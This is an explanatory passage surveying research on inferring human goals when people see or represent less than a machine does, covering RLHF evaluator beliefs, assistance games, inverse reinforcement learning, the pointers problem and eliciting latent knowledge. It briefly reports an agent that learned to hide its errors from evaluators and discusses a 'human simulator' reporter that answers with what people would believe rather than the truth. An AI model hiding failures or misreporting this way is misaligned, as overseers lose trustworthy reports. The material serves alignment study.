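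Here, knowing the evaluator's beliefs solves the problem completely. Rewards belong to states, and the states the agent passes through when it stops after Python also occur in runs whose logs show clearly what happened. The evaluator's scores for those runs therefore determine the value of stopping. Suppose that value is 1, and that an evaluator who sees a log without a NumPy message thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded and gives the log a score of 1.5. If x is the value of a successful installation, then 0.1x + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so x = 6.

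Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated evaluator in four settings where standard training had failed. Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three of them but failed in the fourth, the CUDA example with 50% suspicion. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that setting too.

If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the designers' account of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But for a real task, the designers would still need a probability for every possible run given every possible observation, and nobody forms beliefs in that much detail.

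### Modelling what the evaluator notices

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, which is closer to how people think. For each run,

true return = Σ (actual strength of each feature × its value to the evaluator)

evaluator's score = Σ (believed strength of each feature × its value to the evaluator)

In one example, an evaluator judges pieces of code by four features, one of which is whether the code contains a security vulnerability. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and sees only valid code. Since the evaluator doesn't believe any of the pieces is vulnerable, the feedback contains no information about how bad a vulnerability is, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities would fit it perfectly.

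The problem disappears if the evaluator also judges code whose vulnerability they notice. Suppose they give −5 to valid code with an obvious vulnerability and 2 to valid code whose vulnerability they miss. A vulnerability must then lower the score by 7. A system that can detect the missed vulnerability can correct the 2 to −5, even though the evaluator never learns of the mistake.

Evaluators can therefore make mistakes without ruining the feedback, but they must notice every kind of harm at least some of the time. More precisely, the feedback is sufficient if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believes they have seen. If evaluators never recognise a kind of vulnerability, the designers can't learn how much evaluators would mind it, even with a perfect model of their beliefs, unless the designers know something else about the evaluators'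 values.

Nobody can write down a complete list of an evaluator's features, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representation of a large AI model instead. This works only if a linear map can recover the evaluator's features from the model's representation, much as in Bobu and colleagues' measure of alignment. The same map must also recover the evaluator's mistaken beliefs from a second model that stands in for the evaluator, so the second model must fail to detect any vulnerability the evaluator would miss.

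They suggest building the stand-in by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They have not tested either idea and call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Using an earlier model seems especially doubtful. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tend to struggle with different kinds of questions, so a weaker model may well miss different things than a person would.

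### Should a helpful assistant show everything?

Another approach is to give the agent a different aim. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant have the same reward function, but only the person knows it, and the assistant has to learn it. The assistant gains nothing by merely appearing to do well. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies what such an assistant would show a person when each sees only part of the state.

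In one of their examples, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is switched off, and the installation has a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gains half a point on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on and reveals its errors, unlike the agent in the CUDA example, which learned to hide them.

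Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to withhold anything if it observes nothing the person doesn't, but an assistant that knows more may need to. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of four versions of a program, only one of which works with their other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can influence the choice only by removing versions from the list. The person has a one in four chance of choosing correctly from the full list, and is certain to choose correctly if the assistant removes the three versions that don't work.

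Whether the shorter list is less informative depends on what the person knows about the assistant. If they know that it removes only incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one; otherwise, they have only lost three options. In general, a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs when the assistant withholds observations.

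If the assistant can send messages, it can tell the person which version works and leave the list unchanged. Emmons and colleagues proved that a free and unlimited channel from the assistant to the person always removes this reason for withholding observations. They add that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other.

An assistant may also have a reason to interfere so it can learn what the person wants. If someone always picks from the options in front of them, an assistant could misrepresent those options to learn a preference that the real ones wouldn't reveal. Two-way communication removes the need for this, because the person can say what they prefer.

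Messages don't help when the problem is how the person decides. In Emmons and colleagues' last example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show them a full manual with the exact values, or a summary that shows only which setting is better. The person's mistakes follow the same formula as the evaluator's in RLHF, so they are more frequent when the options are closer in value.

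With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time. With the manual, they almost always choose the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. With β = 1, the person averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small, and it depends on the assumption that people are careless when little is at stake.

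## How does a difference in representation make an agent misread a person's goals?

An agent can learn what people want from their actions as well as from their judgements of its work. The standard method for learning from actions is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the agent learns how to act, whereas in IRL the agent infers the reward function that best explains someone's actions. The agent can learn the wrong thing if that person acts on a different representation of their surroundings from its own, just as it can from evaluators who see only part of its work.

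Rane and colleagues set out the method using Bayes' rule. If ζ is the path a person takes and R is a possible reward function, then

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ)

- P(R) is how plausible R was before the agent saw anything.
- P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with the reward function R would take this path. It is the product of the probabilities of each action along the way.
- P(ζ) is the probability of the path averaged over all the candidates, which makes the answers add up to 1.

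To calculate P(ζ | R), the agent needs a theory of how people turn rewards into actions. IRL usually assumes that people plan almost optimally, apart from some random mistakes, and that they plan with the true layout of the environment, T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. But people often plan with a construal, a simplified version of the situation, so the reward function the agent infers can be wrong.

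### Alice and the unlocked buildings

In Rane and colleagues' example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food place, where she has to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings, some of which are unlocked. She could walk through these to reach it, but she doesn't know they are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that she knows the layout will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

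An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the mistake. Suppose an observer watches Alice make three trips, and at first thinks she is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the fast-food place. When Alice believes she can reach both, she goes to the one she prefers with probability 0.9. On the first trip, she can reach both from the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place.

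Standard IRL treats all three trips as free choices. If Alice prefers the bakery, the probability of these trips is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If she prefers fast food, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The observer therefore puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 0.009/0.090, or 10%.

Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward function and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

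Here T̃ is the layout the person plans with. For Alice, there are two possible layouts, one with the unlocked buildings and one without. If the observer also considers these layouts equally likely, it has four explanations to compare.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | First trip | Other two trips | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 | 1 × 1 | 0.900 |
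| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 | 1 × 1 | 0.100 |

If Alice doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, she has only one option on the last two trips, so she takes it whatever she prefers. The four products add up to 1.09 and the two bakery rows add up to 0.909, so the chance that she prefers the bakery is 0.909/1.09, or about 83%. The observer also infers a 92% chance that she doesn't know about the buildings.

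The first trip matters most. Without it, the chance that she prefers the bakery would be only 36%, because if someone sees no way into the courtyard, their not going to the bakery doesn't show whether they prefer it.

The same mistake is possible outside mazes and cities. Rane and colleagues point out that people who don't apply for financial support may not know that they are eligible. Sometimes the person lacks a concept rather than a fact. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the example of young children who believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An agent that saw a thirsty child choose the tall glass might infer that the child likes tall glasses.

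### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the cost of ignoring the construal. They compare two agents that learn from the same person, one that allows for the construal and one that assumes the person plans with T. The performance gap is the difference in the long-run reward that the two agents then earn on the true task:

performance gap ≤ [γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)²] · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

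- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so it is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.
- |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty.
- max ‖T − T̃‖₁ is the mismatch. For each state and action, we add up the differences between the probabilities that T and T̃ give to each next state, and then take the largest total.

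For example, opening an unlocked door takes Alice inside with probability 1, but in her construal it leaves her in the street with probability 1. The probability of each outcome differs by 1, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible value.

The limit grows in proportion to the mismatch and roughly with the square of the horizon. A small error about where each action leads changes which states the person seems to aim for, and this error accumulates over the steps of the plan. The agent then collects the wrong rewards over the same number of steps. If the largest reward is 1, the limit is 90 times the mismatch for a horizon of 10 steps and 9,900 times the mismatch for a horizon of 100.

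This limit is a worst case and is often far above the real gap. With γ at 0.9, the limit for Alice's door is 180, but the real gap can't exceed 20 because any agent's total reward is between −10 and 10. At this γ, the formula gives a limit below 20 only for mismatches below about 0.22.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula and shows that the gap can reach the limit. It considers a slightly different case, in which the expert acts in another environment, such as a car with different technical characteristics. Alice plans with the wrong layout but walks through the real city. This difference doesn't affect her route, because she never tries the doors, but it would matter for a driver who ignores ice and still slips on it.

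### Mazes and human observers

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated mazes made of blocks. Dark blue squares were solid, but light blue squares, called notches, were passages through the blocks. A simulated person either understood notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either a pink or a yellow goal, which gave four scenarios.

In the hardest scenario, the person preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches. The pink goal was reachable without a notch in only one maze, so the person went to the yellow goal in the other two. The model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to the person preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred pink. When the person understood notches, the two models did about equally well.

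The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal the person taking each path preferred and whether that person knew about the notches.

| Person in the maze | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

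The participants' answers about preferences correlated more strongly with the joint model's (0.97, p = 0.029) than with the reward-only model's (0.76, p = 0.24). Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but each comes from just four scenarios.

The instructions also told participants that people might not notice the notches, and that everyone would go to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason about a construal once someone has suggested it, but not that they would think of it themselves. Even with the hint, 30% got the hard case wrong.

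### When the agent lacks the feature

In these examples the agent represents the whole environment and the person doesn't. Mistakes also happen when the person represents something the agent doesn't. As Bobu and colleagues explain, people give guidance based on their own representation, φ_H, but the robot interprets it as if it were based on the robot's representation, φ_R. If φ_R lacks the feature the person cares about, the robot will attribute the guidance to a feature it does have.

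Suppose the robot on the desk represents only the height and speed of the mug. Its owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and accidentally lifts it by 3 cm. A common rule for learning from such corrections is

new weight = old weight − α · (feature after the push − feature before it)

where α sets the speed of learning. The weights are costs, so a negative weight on height means that higher is better. If the old weight is 0 and α is 0.1, the new weight is −0.3. The robot now carries the mug higher but still takes it over the laptop. If the owner pushes again in the same way, the robot will carry the mug higher still.

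It doesn't help much for the robot to keep track of its uncertainty if it only considers which of its explanations is best. It also has to consider whether any of them is good enough. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot that does this. They assumed that a person chooses a movement with probability proportional to

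e^(−β · cost)

where the cost is a weighted sum of the robot's features and β, as in the model of evaluators' choices, sets how reliably the person picks the better option (at 0, the choice is random). Designers usually fix β in advance. In this study, the robot estimated β along with the weights. If the person's movements look almost random under every possible set of weights, the robot is probably missing a feature. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the correction.

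To estimate β quickly during a task, the robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its estimate is proportional to

1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)

Suppose the owner pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 3 upwards. The squared force is 25, but pushing straight up would have needed a squared force of only 9, a difference of 16. Someone who really wanted the mug higher might push 3 upwards and only 0.5 sideways, a difference of 0.25. The robot's estimate of β would then be 64 times as high, and it would learn much more from that push.

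In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot represented how efficient the movement was and how close the cup came to the table and to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot didn't represent, it had low confidence in every explanation.

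But the method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations, since other people had avoided their bodies by moving straight past the laptop. Richer representations can make this problem worse, because the more features a robot has, the more likely some combination of them will fit any single correction.

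In a second experiment, 12 other people physically corrected the robot while it worked. Estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what people had asked for when it lacked the relevant feature, but made no difference when it had the feature. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but didn't feel that the robot understood them any better. That makes sense, because the robot had avoided learning something false but still hadn't learned what they wanted. An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), notes that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature as well, which is difficult from a single correction.

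### People who overlook or forget things

Recent work has extended the inference of construals to more realistic situations. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied simulated drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road. A driver chooses a set of objects C with probability proportional to

e^(value of the plan made with C − number of objects in C + bias)

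The first two terms favour a small set that still leads to a good plan. The bias covers habits. For example, a driver from southern California may have learned to pay little attention to ice.

In one simulation, a driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Driving on ice loses no points, but the car slips sideways on it 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch but avoids another. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

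An observer using standard IRL might suppose that the driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by giving IRL the true rewards plus an adjustable bonus for driving on ice between cones. They also fitted how randomly the driver acted and how much future rewards counted. The best fit was still poor. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed only one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, overlooking ice and liking ice led to different behaviour, so the behaviour was evidence of a construal. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better.

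The researchers then tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trips each. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers take the cars into account whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about the bias. The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless car company, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. In all these tests the observer already knew the reward function, and no human drivers took part.

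People also act on false beliefs because they forget. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulated people in a T-shaped maze who had to look at an object in one room, remember it and go to the matching arm of the T. At each step, a simulated person had a probability θ of forgetting the object.

With perfect memory (θ = 0), a person looked once and went straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4, a single memory survives three steps 22% of the time, and the person stayed to look several times. At 0.7, the person set off, forgot and went back to check. At 1, the person guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the person who went back liked being in that room.

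Zhu and colleagues estimated θ by simulating, for each of a range of values, many versions of what the person might remember. After every action, the method gave more weight to the versions that had predicted it. After 100 steps, the average error was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the improvement in the first 20 to 30 steps. Different memories can produce similar behaviour, so when the true value was 0.4, the method gave substantial weight to 0.6 before settling on the right answer.

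The researchers also trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted people with good memories and reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen. It told the most forgetful people which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once. But the simulated people forgot in exactly the way the method assumed, and the method was given their goal. Real people are less predictable, and an agent often has to work out their goals as well.

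### Can behaviour alone separate goals from beliefs?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an agent can't infer a person's goals from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

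For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. Alice might want to reach the bakery and plan sensibly with an incomplete map. Or she might want to avoid the bakery but always do the opposite of what would serve her goals. Or she might want nothing and happen to walk that way. If these explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, an agent can't tell which is right by watching Alice in more places.

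Choosing the simplest explanation of Alice's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the explanation's complexity. The claim that Alice wants nothing is also simpler than any realistic account of human psychology. Without further assumptions, any choice an agent makes for Alice is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

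Inference therefore needs assumptions that don't come from behaviour. Rane and colleagues assume that people plan sensibly given their construal, which rules out an Alice who works against her own goals. This seems reasonable, since people routinely make such assumptions about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. But an agent with the wrong assumptions can be confidently wrong, so the objection still matters in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far people can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred rewards become wrong.

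Even with sensible assumptions, an observer can't fully separate a person's goals from their beliefs by watching what they do. The answer of 83% for Alice assumes an even initial chance that she doesn't know about the unlocked buildings. With an initial chance of 5%, the answer would be about 40%, and with 1% it would be 18%. The observer concludes that she prefers the bakery only if the initial chance is above about 8%.

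In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) found the same kind of ambiguity when they inferred preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model gives a 59% chance that the person prefers the café but gives in to temptation when passing the shop. That probability rises if the observer thinks people rarely act at random.

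In another example, someone takes a long route to the café. An agent can't tell from the route alone whether they were avoiding the doughnut shop or heading for a noodle shop that they didn't know was closed.

People have the same difficulty when they try to infer an AI system's goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with the flaws in how it acts on them, but must first assume how likely different preferences and flaws are. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well anyone can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new situations, even assuming the agent acts on a model of the world.

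### What other evidence can help?

An observer who accepts that Alice plans sensibly can learn more by changing the situation. Suppose someone tells her about the unlocked buildings before a fourth trip. The chance that she prefers the bakery then rises from 83% to 98% if she goes there, and falls to 36% if she still goes to the fast-food place. More generally, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an observer who chooses the right environments can remove all the ambiguity that comes from having seen someone in too few of them. The proof assumes that the person acts optimally, so it doesn't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

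An agent can also track what a person has had the chance to see. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) developed a method for a robot to estimate, from its own observations, what a teammate believes about a household as both move around it, and tested it in simulation and on a real robot. If the robot saw the laptop move while the laptop's owner was out of the room, it has reason to think that the owner's belief about what is on the desk is out of date, whatever the owner wants.

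What people say is also evidence of their goals, even when it is unclear. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested language models in a game where a simulated person needs keys to reach a gem. In one case, the person walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem they seem to want is behind both the red door and a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys. Given worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, did about as well as 52 human participants across 20 such scenarios.

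An agent can act helpfully without understanding what someone believes. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) asked language models to describe other parties' beliefs and to make a decision that depended on them. A GPT model made 183 correct decisions, but it got some of the beliefs wrong in 70 of those cases. A Gemini model did so in only 11 of its 188 correct decisions. A decision may depend on just one belief, so errors about the others can go unnoticed until a later decision depends on them.

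Correct beliefs weren't always enough to complete a task either. When the researchers supplied them, a model with 27 billion parameters completed 30 of 40 tasks, up from 22, but one with 4 billion completed only 8, up from 5.

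## What if the things people care about have no counterpart in the machine's model?

An agent could work out exactly what Alice wants and believes and still not know how to act on it. Her wishes are about bakeries, friends and other people's happiness, which are entities and features in her representation of the world. The agent may use a representation that contains none of them and still predict the world better than she does. Alignment researcher John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), named for the way people's ideas seem to point to real things, even when it is unclear what those things are.

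Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks that world about as highly as a similar one without the genocide. In another world, the pictures include a news report about mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one.

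Evaluators who see only part of an agent's work cause the same kind of failure. The obvious remedy is for the AI to improve the world itself rather than the person's impression of it. Wentworth argues that it is hard to say what this means. In his formal version, a person chooses the action with the highest value of

E[u(X) | action]

Here u is a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does, and X stands for the variables in the person's model of the world. Most of these are *latent variables*, which nobody observes directly but help explain what people do observe. For example, people infer a friend's happiness from their face and words. People care about the real value of these variables, not just their estimate of it. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago hopes the friend is happy, even if they will never find out.

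But the variable "happiness" is defined only within the person's model. If the AI uses that model, it will make the person's mistakes, but its own model may lack the variables the person's values depend on. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem, because the actions may not fit their model either. Genetic engineering, for instance, might have made no sense to a premodern thinker.

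### How the correspondence can fail

Some variables have no counterpart at all. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, when there are no ghosts.

Some things people care about have several possible counterparts in the machine's model. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives the example of depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI's model contains only the symptoms, and a patient scores 8 out of 10 on each of four. One treatment would lower all four to 4, and another would remove two and leave two at 8. Both bring the average score to 4, but the second is better if we count the remaining symptoms, and the first is better if we look at the worst one. The AI could predict both outcomes perfectly without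 knowing which treatment does more to relieve depression.

The machine's model may also contain a counterpart that no one can identify. A capable language model uses the word "happy" correctly, so something inside it probably corresponds to what people mean. But designers who want an AI to make people happy need a training signal that tracks happiness itself, rather than whatever leads people to say that someone is happy.

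Demski separates the mismatch between models from several problems that often accompany it. One is that people can't evaluate complicated options well, even by their own standards. Another is that behaviour doesn't reveal values without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. A third is that an AI might change people's values to make them easier to satisfy.

Wentworth's approach suggests translating a person's values into the AI's model as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI should then recognise the failure rather than use the best one available. He proposes testing instead whether people have good reason to believe that the AI's estimates track the thing they care about. For example, people might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than their own, without understanding the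 psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimates must match the truth as people conceive of it, not just people's estimates, because otherwise the AI could pass the test by misleading them.

An AI can ignore ghosts if there are none, so Demski also reworks the ghost example. He imagines people who justify honesty, diligence and not killing relatives by saying these please their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep those values, abandon them, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. An AI might predict their reaction, but the people themselves wouldn't necessarily trust it.

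One reply to Demski's post questions whether this is a serious problem, because most of a person's values don't depend on any single belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually keep protecting their family. Another reply points out that even a small case is ambiguous, since a person who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in or because they like the smell. An AI would have to decide which of these reasons still counts.

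### An agent that replaces its own model

The same problem can arise within one agent when its model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its current *ontology*, the set of things that exist in its model. For example, a designer might tell an agent that understands classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would then have no clear meaning.

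An agent could avoid such a crisis by valuing only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may manipulate it. He instead looks for a map from the new model to the old one, so that

new utility of state s = Σ M(r | s) · old utility of r

where M(r | s) is the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state r in the old one.

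His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

A program searches for M together with a second map, from the old model to the new one. It adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new position into the old model, predicts a move there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

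The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column adds an invented goal, in which the old positions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New position | Corresponding old position | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility with the graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same inputs and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

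The method also preserves predictions but not the designer's purposes. Suppose the designer wanted the agent at the right end because a lamp hangs three steps from the left wall. The agent should then stand in position 4, but the method gives that position a utility of 0. If a better model splits one old state into two that both map back to it, the method scores them equally, even if the designer would care a great deal about the difference.

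### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Even when a machine's model contains what people want to know, people need a way to get it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this problem ELK. It describes an imaginary vault in which an AI protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

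Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still showed it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

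Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator would check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
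|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it on camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera hides the theft | No | "No" | "Yes" |

If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator does better than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, and looked for a possible case in which each would fail. One way is to penalise complexity, since the translator needs only something like a dictionary, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and less like a person, and the model of human reasoning does not, so the simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough.

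Another approach is to compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical thefts, only one of which people could detect. A human simulator would report only the detectable theft, which might reveal that it is a human simulator. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass such checks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

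These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. The researchers wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, but they thought it plausible that ordinary training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter in practice. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The dictionary would be short if machines tended to form the same concepts as people. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, is that a small summary of a system usually contains everything about it that matters far away, that human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on the rest of a machine depends on little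 more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth adds in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that science could hardly work if such summaries were rare.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as the gas at opposite ends of a box, and let L be a latent variable in a person's model, such as the temperature. L is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

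- *Mediation* means that for someone who knows L, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L).
- *Redundancy* means that X₁ alone is enough to work out L, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end, and once you know the temperature, measuring the molecules at one end gives you almost no further information about those at the other.

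Suppose a machine makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains the connection between them with a latent variable of its own. If L is natural, the machine's variable must determine L, because it has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including L.

No other kind of variable has this guarantee. The machine could use X₁ as its latent variable, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. A variable that is always translatable must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

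The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and both batches usually have the same majority. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

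The guarantee can fail for a concept like depression. Suppose that sleep and mood are each good or bad equally often, and that they match 75% of the time. A person might explain this with a hidden condition, depression, that matches each of them about 85% of the time. But a machine could explain it as bad sleep causing low mood. Its model would then contain sleep but not depression, which nobody can work out from sleep alone. With dozens of symptoms, depression could be approximately natural if each half of the list gave nearly the same estimate of it.

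The theorem assumes that the person and the machine divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them. It therefore doesn't apply to the parts of the world that the machine predicts better than the person does, which is where the pointers problem is most worrying.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

One objection raised in the discussion of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) was that people in the same environment can develop different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. This is evidence against the idea that everyone converges on the same concepts. It is weaker evidence against the possibility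 of translating between different concepts, since anthropologists eventually understood the method.

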